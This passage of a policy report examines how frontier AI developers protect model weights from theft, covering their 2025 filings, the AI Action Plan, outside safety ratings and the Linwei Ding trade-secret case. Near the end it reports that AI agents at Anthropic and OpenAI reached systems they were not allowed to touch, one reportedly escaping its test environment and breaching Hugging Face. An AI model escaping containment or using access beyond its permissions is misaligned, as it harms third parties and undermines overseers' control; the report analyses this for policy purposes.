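| Threat intelligence | Classified and unclassified channels with intelligence agencies; more spying on rival AI projects | Classified intelligence for companies in a voluntary partnership | More sharing of threat information |
| Clearances | Faster for industry staff | Faster for company sites | No request |
| Standards | For the machines that train and run models, and for confidential computing | For safeguarding frontier models; security controls in allied data centres | Guidelines on security protocols |
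| Research | A study of security for highly agentic models | No request on lab security | Joint work on data-centre security, chip security and confidential computing |
| Government purchasing | Rules that reward stronger security | Faster approval of AI products | Faster approval of AI products |
| Export controls on weights | Yes, for "certain model weights" | Doubtful | No request |
| State laws on frontier models | No request | Override them | Override them |
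| Disclosure | Encourage companies to reveal more about their security | Protect what companies tell the government | Oppose broad mandates |

### Why one theft would hurt the chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China so that Chinese developers have less computing power for training models. Model weights are the product of that computing power, so a thief who copies them gets the benefit of chips that the thief's country could not buy. Anthropic concluded that the theft of "even a single frontier model could significantly harm the entire export control regime". It added that the controls make American models more tempting to steal because the models are harder to match by other means.

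Stealing a trained model could save a chip buyer years, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 operations and that one of Nvidia's H100 chips does 400 trillion useful operations a second. A developer with 30,000 chips would finish in about 96 days, while a buyer with 1,700 chips would need more than four and a half years. If that buyer stole a finished model that fits on eight chips, they could run about 200 copies of it immediately. Anthropic was worried about orders of nearly 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million, because export rules would let buyers in many countries place them without review.

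The thief would still want more chips, because two hundred copies can't serve a country and don't produce the next model. In its filing, Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China, because it is very good at generating text. Developers now improve their models by having them generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, so a shortage of such chips would hold back a thief who wanted to build on a stolen model.

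The damage from a theft also depends on how far ahead the stolen model is. Lehane described DeepSeek's R1 as at best on par with several American models. If that was the gap in March 2025, a thief would have gained months. Chip controls are meant to widen the gap, which would make a theft more damaging. That is a good reason to combine them with lab security, though a single theft would weaken the controls rather than undo them.

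Anthropic used the risk of weight theft to argue for more electricity. It expected a single training run to need about five gigawatts by 2027 and called for another 50 gigawatts of capacity for AI in the United States by then. It warned that developers short of power might move their work, or their stored weights, to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where governments could steal the weights or use them as leverage.

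### Anthropic's eight measures

Four of the measures concern intelligence. Anthropic wanted channels between developers and the intelligence agencies, similar to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) that sectors such as banking already have. It also wanted developers to work with American agencies and their closest foreign partners to track what adversaries can do, and it wanted those agencies to make spying on foreign AI projects a top priority.

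The fourth request was for faster security clearances, which the other three partly depend on. An agency can share classified information only with people who have a clearance. If it learns that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit a developer's engineers, it may not be able to tell a head of security without a clearance how it knows, or which engineers to watch.

The other four requests could eventually lead to new obligations. Anthropic wanted NIST to write cyber and physical security standards for the clusters that train and run models, and separate standards for confidential computing, to protect weights while they are in use. NIST is not a regulator, so companies don't have to follow its standards until a law or a contract requires it. Anthropic suggested using contracts, with federal purchasing rules that reward developers for adopting stronger security for the systems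 federal agencies use.

This was close to Anthropic's 2023 proposal but less specific. The 2023 proposal named two-party control and two software standards, whereas the 2025 filing named no controls, so developers could support it without knowing what they would have to build.

The last measure was a study by the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence of the security that highly agentic models might need. These models carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic wanted "sufficient control over" them as well as protection for them, because a model that acts on its own could attack the company's systems from inside. Sixteen months after Anthropic made this request in March 2025, OpenAI's own agents got into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

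Anthropic ended by asking the administration to find ways to encourage developers to share more about how they test their models and protect them from theft. It didn't ask for a legal requirement to share this information. Its request was the only one from the three companies that would have directly helped outsiders compare developers' security.

### OpenAI's conditions for other countries

OpenAI's requests for model weight security mainly concerned data centres abroad. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and move more countries into the first, which would include American allies and others unlikely to let the chips leak to China.

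In return, data centres in those countries might have to meet several conditions:

- cybersecurity, weight security and personnel security controls, kept up to date and ideally coordinated among governments
- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips
- control by companies with headquarters in first-tier countries
- no relationships with the military or intelligence services of China and its allies

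Personnel security usually includes checks on staff, so the first condition could reduce the insider threat as well as hacking. Countries with a record of allowing chips to be diverted would face extra conditions, including hardware that makes this harder. These requirements are sensible, and OpenAI would have had to meet them at any such site where it put its own models. But it proposed no matching requirement for data centres in the United States.

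OpenAI was less keen on export controls for the weights themselves. Lehane wrote that such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models, which he wanted other countries to use instead of Chinese ones. A licence requirement could delay OpenAI each time it installed a model abroad and wouldn't stop a hacker, so a company could reasonably oppose it and still take theft seriously.

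### OpenAI's request to override state law

The request about state law is harder to reconcile with concern about theft. Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership that would give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government, with the Commerce Department overseeing it. Participants would get classified intelligence on threats such as Chinese economic espionage, an easier path to government contracts, and protection for any information they shared.

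They would also get protection from liability, including preemption, meaning federal law would override state law. Lehane wanted to preempt state regulations "that focus on frontier model security" and gave California's SB 1047 as his one example. According to a footnote in the proposal, this would take an act of Congress.

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers, and later to hire outside auditors. OpenAI probably meant more than theft by "security", since the bill was mostly about stopping models from causing disasters. But a federal law that overrode bills like it would also have removed their rules on protecting weights.

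OpenAI argued that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and that complying with a patchwork of laws would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored it. Those bills covered every aspect of AI, and probably few of them dealt with frontier models. The case for national rules is stronger for lab security, because state governments know much less about foreign spies than the intelligence agencies do.

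OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership rather than national rules. The government would coordinate technical standards for safeguarding frontier models, but Lehane did not say that participants would have to meet them to get the legal protection. Under this proposal, a developer with weak defences might have faced no binding American rule on how it guarded its weights.

### Faster approvals

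In the filing, OpenAI also asked the government to approve its products and premises faster. Companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies normally need authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that checks their security. Lehane wrote that this took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial equivalents, and that there was no clear evidence it made government data safer.

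He suggested a shorter route for companies that met criteria including a SOC 2 audit, which OpenAI already had, and a recent attempt by an outside firm to break in, "with all findings addressed". The second is a real security condition, and stricter than anything OpenAI had published about its own tests. But it would presumably apply to the service an agency buys, not to the computers where researchers train the next model. OpenAI also wanted a temporary waiver to let agencies experiment with real data about a year earlier than the rules allowed.

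The other request concerned facility clearances, which let a company handle classified work. OpenAI wrote that getting one could take a year or longer. It wanted to build custom models trained on classified data, and expected many national security agencies to need the weights on their own premises.

This arrangement would create more copies of valuable weights, which RAND advised against, though some copies would be in buildings better guarded than any commercial data centre. Whether it made theft easier would depend mostly on the agency running the machines.

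### Google and the joint filing

Google devoted one paragraph of its filing to lab security, in the part about government use of AI. It wrote that joint research with the government could lead to breakthroughs in data-centre security, chip security and confidential computing. It also wanted the government to share more information on threats to AI systems and on attackers who use AI. Elsewhere it asked NIST to continue its work on frontier security and to develop guidelines for "responsible scaling and security protocols".

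All of this would be useful to a developer trying to protect its weights, but Google did not mention theft or say how strong the protocols should be. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had argued that weight security is a collective-action problem. Google could have used the filing to ask the government to solve that problem by requiring the same protection from every developer. Instead, it asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, within a national framework "focused on protecting national security".

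Google also opposed forced disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. A developer could satisfy both this position and Anthropic's closing request by describing its defences to the government in confidence, even though the two seem opposed.

The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, submitted its own filing on 14 March. It listed securing frontier models as one of its areas of work and asked for better ways to measure AI risks, government testing, international standards and more information-sharing between agencies (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). It made no specific request about weight theft. The Forum represents six companies, including Meta, that want different things, which may explain why its filing was so general.

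### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's filing mostly defended publishing weights. Export restrictions threaten a company that intends to publish its weights much more than theft does. In the passages that Platformer quoted, Meta wrote that export controls on open models would "take the U.S. out of that race" and let Chinese companies set the standard.

PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a trade-press summary, lists nothing on weight theft among the main requests of Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. It reports that Amazon focused on energy, skills, international standards and government use of AI, while Microsoft wanted power, data, training and AI for national defence. The article is weak evidence that the three companies didn't raise weight theft, because it is short enough that it could easily have left out a paragraph like Google's, and it omits Anthropic's whole section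 on lab security.

Dinesh's longer comparison in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* doesn't mention any such request by the three either. It does record that Amazon joined OpenAI and Google in asking for federal preemption, while Microsoft preferred voluntary, industry-led standards. CrowdStrike did ask for robust protection of AI systems and their training data, according to PYMNTS, but it is a security company that sells such protection.

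### Which requests would cost the companies something?

Most of the requests would have benefited the companies. Threat intelligence, clearances and quicker approvals would have helped them do business or defend themselves, at the government's expense. Preemption would have spared them costs that states might impose, but would not by itself have made any model harder to steal. Some of the requests would also have benefited the public, since a developer that knows how a foreign intelligence service operates has a better chance of keeping it out.

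Requests that might have cost a developer money or restricted what it could do were less common, and Anthropic made most of them. Its proposed standards, purchasing rules and study could all have led to requirements it would have to meet, and restrictions on exporting weights would have limited where it could install its models. OpenAI's conditions for allied data centres were also requests of this kind. Google's proposed guidelines would probably have burdened it the least, because they were voluntary and it already had a large security operation.

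None of the three companies asked the government to require outside audits of how developers protect their model weights. OpenAI had included AI-specific audits and trusted computing for AI chips among its six proposals in May 2024, but it asked for neither in March 2025. Anthropic was willing to consider mandatory tests of what models can do if evidence showed critical national security risks, but it did not extend this to tests of its own security.

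### What the July plan contains

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. It lists policy goals and recommended actions for federal agencies, and the law firm McDermott called it "nonbinding" in *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025). The table draws on the text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

| Request | Closest provision in the plan | Main difference |
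|---|---|---|
| Help for developers against theft (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers against hackers, insider threats and other risks | Doesn't specify what help |
| Channels for sharing threats (all three) | An AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security | Aimed at critical infrastructure sectors in general |
| More intelligence on rival AI projects (Anthropic) | Agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute" such intelligence | Very similar |
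| Security standards for AI clusters (Anthropic) | Standards for high-security AI data centres | Only for military and intelligence use |
| Security in allied data centres (OpenAI) | Exports of American AI must meet US-approved security requirements | Doesn't specify the requirements |
| Preemption of state laws (OpenAI, Google) | Agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding | Discourages state laws but doesn't override them |

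Only the first provision is directly about protecting developers, and it consists of a single recommended action. It mentions "insider threats", a term none of the three companies had used in their requests.

The data-centre provision is the most ambitious. It calls for sites that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the attackers RAND placed at SL5. It does not cover a developer's own research clusters unless the government uses them for sensitive work. It could still help developers indirectly, because a cloud company that learns to build such a site for an intelligence agency could build another for Anthropic.

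The plan's provisions on developers, data centres and cybersecurity include nothing on faster clearances for AI companies, standards for confidential computing, or purchasing rules that reward lab security. They also contain no version of Anthropic's request that developers share more about their defences.

### Did the companies get what they asked for?

Dinesh argues that similarities between the filings and the plan "should not be attributed to coincidence", because agencies must consider the comments they receive. That duty comes from the law on making binding regulations, and the plan isn't a binding regulation. Even if the duty applied, an official could consider a comment without adopting it.

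Others made the same proposals. The think tank IFP (2025) asked the government in its own submission to "accelerate and secure" the building of data centres and to improve the enforcement of export controls. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already told agencies to give AI developers timely information on threats, and had made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority. Anthropic cited that memorandum elsewhere in its filing, so it was partly asking the new administration to continue Biden's policy.

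Dinesh's strongest evidence is that the plan repeats some very specific suggestions from Meta and OpenAI on permits for data centres. No provision on lab security matches a filing that closely. The lobbying record doesn't show an obvious winner either. Of the eight companies in the study, Anthropic had spent the least on federal lobbying since 2020, at $1.4 million, compared with Meta's $90.9 million. Yet the plan includes both stronger enforcement of chip controls, which Anthropic wanted, and support for open models, which Meta wanted.

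### What the government did next

Anthropic had little success on export controls. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. That summer the government also moved to license sales of H20 chips to China, which Anthropic had asked it to block.

OpenAI had more success with faster approvals. In August 2025 FedRAMP began to prioritize certain AI services. In October OpenAI wrote to the White House again, in response to a request for information on rules that hold back AI. Issuing that request was one of the plan's first recommendations. Lehane (2025) praised the plan and listed four goals. The first was more electricity, with a target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The last was for frontier AI to continue to protect national security, including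 through its use by federal agencies.

It is unclear how much the agencies had done about lab security by October 2026. The plan names agencies to lead most of the work but sets no deadlines by which to judge their progress. Much of the work would also be secret. A classified briefing for a developer's security team might leave no public trace, though a published standard for data centres would be easy to find.

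In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, noted that many people objected because it would also have overridden state consumer protection laws. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on a national framework for AI. NetChoice, a technology trade association, presented it as a response to the patchwork of state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but it could not repeal them, for the reason OpenAI had given in its footnote. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, took effect in January 2026.

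## Did spending, staffing and outside ratings match the words?

Outsiders cannot tell whether frontier developers' spending and hiring for lab security matched what their statements implied. No developer appears to publish a security budget, and the main outside ratings assess what companies write more than how well they defend themselves. In the best-documented theft, a Google engineer copied secrets about the company's AI supercomputers for almost a year. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The clearest cases of a developer giving something up for security came in 2026, after trouble with the companies' own AI agents.

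### What would count as evidence

A company can easily say that protecting its model weights is a top priority. Better evidence would be what it gives up to protect them, such as money, staff who could be building products, or research time lost to slower, safer procedures. But a company can spend heavily on security and still leave one route to the weights open. Independent audits would show more, if the auditors try to reach the weights and someone publishes at least a summary of the results.

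A clean record over a few years proves little about a company's security, although a record of thefts prevented and suffered would be the most direct evidence. Suppose one company has a 10 per cent chance of losing its model weights each year and another has a 1 per cent chance. Over three years, the first has a 73 per cent chance of losing nothing and the second has a 97 per cent chance, so both will probably look safe. A company can also look safe because it failed to notice a theft.

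### Money and people

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index does not grade their spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

Even a large published total for security could include very little for protecting model weights, because a developer also has to protect customers' conversations, payment details and offices. Google's total would be especially hard to compare with the others, because the central teams that help protect its models also protect the rest of the company.

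Information about staffing is nearly as scarce. Anthropic's security team was small in 2023, and OpenAI has set no public target for the round-the-clock staff that its safety committee recommended. Meta named an "AI Security Team" in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, but a team with that name might guard weights or study attacks on the models themselves.

Senior appointments are easier to see than team sizes. But Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board doesn't show how many engineers work on access controls, or how the company responds when a researcher complains that they are too slow.

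### Audits, certificates and bounties

Outside firms have tested some of OpenAI's defences, and outside auditors suggested improvements to Anthropic's ASL-3 design. Neither company published the results. Certificates such as SOC 2 don't replace those results, since a company can hold one without showing that it could stop an employee from copying a model.

Companies' written safety policies contain little more about audits. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the policies of 12 developers. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, employees who check other departments' work and are meant to be independent of them (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). A company might still use internal auditors without mentioning them in its policy.

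In discussing tests of whether models are dangerous, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit" and Google DeepMind "no formal audit". This doesn't rule out that someone had tested the companies' defences against theft. The institute also credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

A company's maximum bug bounty, the most it will pay an outsider for reporting a flaw, is a poor guide to how much it values its model weights. OpenAI's maximum of $100,000 is about 0.13 per cent of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so a dishonest hacker who found a route to the weights might get a much better offer elsewhere, though most people who report flaws are presumably not choosing between a bounty and a crime. The maximum also doesn't indicate how much the company has paid out.

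In 2024 Transformer reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, from these programmes. This was a gap in their safety work, but a jailbreak doesn't give anyone the model's weights. For preventing theft, it matters more whether a programme covers the servers and login systems around the model. Even a generous programme can't test the insider threat, because no company will let outsiders try to bribe its engineers.

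### What the outside ratings scored

Three projects have compared developers' safety practices more broadly than Wang and colleagues did when they checked the White House commitments. Anthropic came first in all three, but with low marks.

| Rating | Companies | Selected overall scores | What it covers on theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, xAI F | No separate grade for weight security |
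| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 7 | Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI 3%, Microsoft 3% | Preparation for attacks by the most capable states |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 12 | Anthropic 34%, median 18%, Cohere 8% | Written commitments to contain models |

For the Future of Life Institute's index, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of nine companies. Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their own fields, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

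None of the 37 indicators is specifically about stealing weights. The closest is part of the domain on safety frameworks, which covers how a company plans to contain dangerous models. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind there for matching its danger thresholds to RAND's security levels. This is a sensible plan, but it doesn't show which level Google has reached.

The survey asked each company how much of its published safety framework it had put into practice. OpenAI answered that implementation was in progress. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs. The form asked companies giving that answer to say what was missing, but neither did so in its published answer. Google DeepMind claimed to have fully implemented everything required by "the policy and the risks we have detected". The reference to detected risks matters because Google recommends stronger security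 only for models that reach certain thresholds. Nobody checked these answers, and the institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, was the only one of the three to publish a separate score for security. On its scorecard of 13 July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent for "prep for extreme security", Anthropic scored 3 per cent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero.

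These scores measure whether a company is preparing to protect its weights and code from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, by the time AI greatly speeds up research. That is a very demanding standard, close to RAND's SL5, and a company could stop every criminal gang and still score close to zero. The scorecard is reasonable evidence that developers had shown little public preparation for attacks by the strongest states, but weak evidence about their everyday defences.

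Security also had little effect on the overall scores. It carried 12 per cent of the weight, so Anthropic's security score of 3 per cent added less than half a percentage point to its total of 27 per cent. A perfect security score would have raised it to about 39. Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so his scores don't cover any later improvement.

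SaferAI worked only from companies' published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each score. They took their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies are supposed to decide in advance how much risk to accept and what to do as they near that limit.

For theft, this means a rule that when a model shows a measurable sign of danger, such as helping novices in a weapons test, the company must meet a measurable standard of protection, such as keeping out a particular class of attacker. If the company can't meet the standard, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can. It should also be able to explain why that level of protection would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

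SaferAI's study grouped protection against theft with safeguards against misuse under "risk treatment". The median company scored 21 per cent in that category. A company that copied the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Developers could therefore have written much stronger policies without inventing anything new, although the study doesn't show that carrying them out would have been cheap.

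SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), an earlier edition scored a principle at zero if a company's framework did not mention it and at 100 per cent if the company had implemented it in exemplary fashion. A framework can only show what a company says it does or plans to do, although the top score appears to measure what the company has done.

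### Why the ratings measure disclosure

Like Wang and colleagues, these raters can score only what companies publish. A developer that published 30 pages about mediocre defences would get a better score than one that described excellent defences only to its board. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

Anthropic's three first places are also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the ratings overlap. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence in its safety frameworks domain, and drew on AI Lab Watch for safety research. A company that publishes long and detailed policies has an advantage in all three ratings.

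Some of the criteria measure agreement with the raters. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. SaferAI scored companies against a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had proposed with others. All these choices have reasonable arguments behind them, but a company that rejects them will lose marks however well it guards its weights.

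The ratings are more useful for catching changes in what companies promise, which outsiders can check by comparing two versions of a document. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation, and several companies that measured their risk against that of competitors. They warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

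The institute also says in its summary that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It based this finding on the companies' commercial decisions and their positions on new laws, so the finding doesn't show whether their conduct matched their words on theft.

### What insiders and visitors have said

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government on AI risks, warned in a 2025 report that American AI projects were badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. The report drew on accounts from people who had worked inside developers or toured their buildings, and who can describe things that no policy mentions.

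The report deserves some weight, because the people best placed to know about weak security often can't speak openly. But it relied on unnamed sources, so readers can't tell how senior they were, whether they had a grievance, or whether the company had since fixed the problems they described. The report also came from people with an interest in the subject, since an alarming report tends to increase demand for advice on national security. These problems don't make the report wrong, but its individual stories are better treated as leads than as established facts.

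RAND's 2024 study also relied partly on unnamed people at frontier developers, but it described its method in more detail and drew on a wider range of experts. Its finding that developers had not fully implemented the most urgent measures is therefore probably the best evidence from insiders, though it is now more than two years old.

Some insider accounts concern safety in general rather than security. Transformer quoted an OpenAI whistleblower who had told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. If this is true, OpenAI put speed ahead of caution in 2024. It may also have put speed ahead of security, but the whistleblower didn't say so.

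Silence from employees isn't very reassuring either. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers thought the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of the companies' policies, and they faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. An engineer who knows that too many people have access to the model weights has good reason to keep quiet, especially when describing the weakness in public could help a thief.

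### The engineer who copied Google's secrets

The case of Linwei Ding has produced many court records, which are much better evidence than anonymous accounts. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer.

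The files contained secrets about how to build and run the machines that train models: Google's AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The reported charges do not mention any model's weights.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese technology company called Rongshu meanwhile offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and that he joined its meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and proposed to copy and improve it. Prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China, an intern used his identification card so that he would appear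 to be at work.

Google failed for almost a year to stop an employee, Ding, from copying some of its most valuable AI secrets. Restricting access to model weights wouldn't have helped, because he didn't need them. Limits on outgoing data would have helped very little. Prosecutors eventually put the total at more than 1,000 files. If the files averaged one megabyte each, 1,000 of them would have passed through a limit of one megabyte per second in about 17 minutes. Ding also uploaded them to one of Google's own services, which may have looked less suspicious than sending them to an outside server.

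Ding had finished uploading before Google published its Secure AI Framework in June 2023, so the case can't show that Google broke its later promises. But in July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would protect its model weights from insiders as it would its most valuable trade secrets. Five months later, Ding could still download trade secrets he had taken from the company, so Google's protection of trade secrets may not have been a very demanding standard.

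In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, after an 11-day trial. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the material to benefit the People's Republic of China.

On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until later in 2023.

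On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, which may be for Google's costs. He is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), which it can do without proving its case to a jury.

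In his August ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Perhaps the copying was persistent and the rest of the plan was poor. If the August description is even partly right, it reflects badly on Google's defences at the time, because a well-trained spy would have been harder to catch.

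The case supports Amodei's warning that research secrets are easy to take, but gives less support to his warning about Chinese espionage. Ding meant to use the secrets in China, though prosecutors failed to prove that he set out to help its government. One case also can't show how often other thieves succeed.

### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

By early October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that the weights of a leading closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Claude or Gemini, had been stolen. Known losses include research details taken from OpenAI in 2023 and leaked models from Meta and Mistral. Meta was already sharing the weights of its model, Llama, with approved researchers before the leak.

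This record is mildly encouraging, since a thief who wanted attention or quick money would probably have published or sold a copy, and someone would have noticed. But a foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to use a stolen model quietly. The developer might not know about the theft, and if it did, California's law would probably not require it to report it. OpenAI did not voluntarily disclose its smaller loss in 2023.

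In July 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for a requirement that companies disclose security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. Such a law would make a lack of reported incidents stronger evidence of good security, although companies can't report thefts they haven't discovered.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

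In 2026, AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI reached external systems that they were not supposed to touch. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. It also said it was tightening its infrastructure controls, even if this slowed research (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation*, 2026).

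These steps are better evidence of commitment than a policy or a board appointment, because each meant giving up something the company badly wanted. At a guess of $500,000 a year for each Anthropic engineer, the move takes $75 million worth of work a year away from its products. OpenAI gave up research time while its competitors were still training models.

It is harder to tell how much of this protects the weights from theft. The 150 engineers are divided among three subjects, and one of them, making the service more reliable, doesn't help with that. A misbehaving agent also starts inside the company's systems, while an outside thief first has to get in. Some defences work against both, such as blocking unapproved connections and keeping passwords where neither can read them. But an isolated test environment that holds an agent doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights from a different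 machine.

The companies also had little choice about responding. Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so OpenAI had to explain itself to the victim, the press and Congress. A stolen copy of a model might never cause that kind of embarrassment. The events of 2026 show that both developers will make real sacrifices after a public failure, but are only modest evidence of what either would spend to prevent a theft that nobody else could see.

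## Why do the companies argue for stronger security?

Frontier developers mostly say they guard their models because a thief could use one to hurt many people. Critics have suggested other reasons, including money, government business, an advantage over rivals and a better reputation. The best test of these explanations so far is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have legally required developers to protect their models from theft. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, mainly over other provisions. Commercial interest explains most of what the four companies did, but it doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position. That suggests some real concern about misuse, though Anthropic resisted several provisions that would have constrained it.

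### Misuse and money

Jason Clinton told VentureBeat in 2023 that Anthropic guarded its weights mainly to keep powerful technology from spreading. The company made a stronger claim in a July 2024 letter to a California legislator, writing that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2024). Few companies write that about their own industry, and if Anthropic means it, it should support binding rules even when they cost it money.

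A company could want stronger security for commercial reasons alone, without any concern for the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* explains that closed developers are betting that customers will pay for access and help cover the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on data centres. A stolen model could compete with the original. A company with only this motive would spend money on security and welcome free help from the government. But it would have little reason to ask for rules, because it would already want to protect its property, and a rule might make it spend more than the property justifies.

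Both motives lead to the same locks and access lists, so a company's defences don't show which one it has. Its position on binding rules is better evidence of its motive.

### Government business

Casey Newton of Platformer argued in March 2025 that Anthropic was describing AI risks in national security terms to get the Trump administration's attention. He noticed that Anthropic's proposals used the word "safety" only when referring to the government's AI Safety Institute. Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, seemed to think the company was sincerely concerned about the risks but chose its wording for tactical reasons.

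A less generous explanation is that a reputation for good security helps a company win the government's trust, and then its contracts. OpenAI's proposals that month included faster federal approval of its products and premises. Edward Snowden suspected that OpenAI's ties to the NSA were about surveillance.

Companies may have talked more about China once Trump was in office because they wanted government business. That motive is a poor explanation for Anthropic's support in 2024 for a state bill that offered it no contracts.

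### Rivals, open models and reputation

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. Fortune (2024) reported similar suspicions about Altman's May 2023 call for regulation. A company with billions in revenue can pay for guards, auditors and lawyers, while the same costs might bankrupt a start-up. If large developers want rules that hold back smaller competitors, we would expect them to favour standards that only they can meet and thresholds low enough to cover small firms.

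Other critics think the real target is open models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained about policymakers who discuss weights "like munitions rather than a medium". He was recommending a Stanford brief that argues open models reduce market concentration. If lawmakers decide that weights are dangerous enough to protect from theft, they may also decide to restrict their publication, and closed developers would then compete with fewer free models. Clinton answered that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. Google also publishes some models itself.

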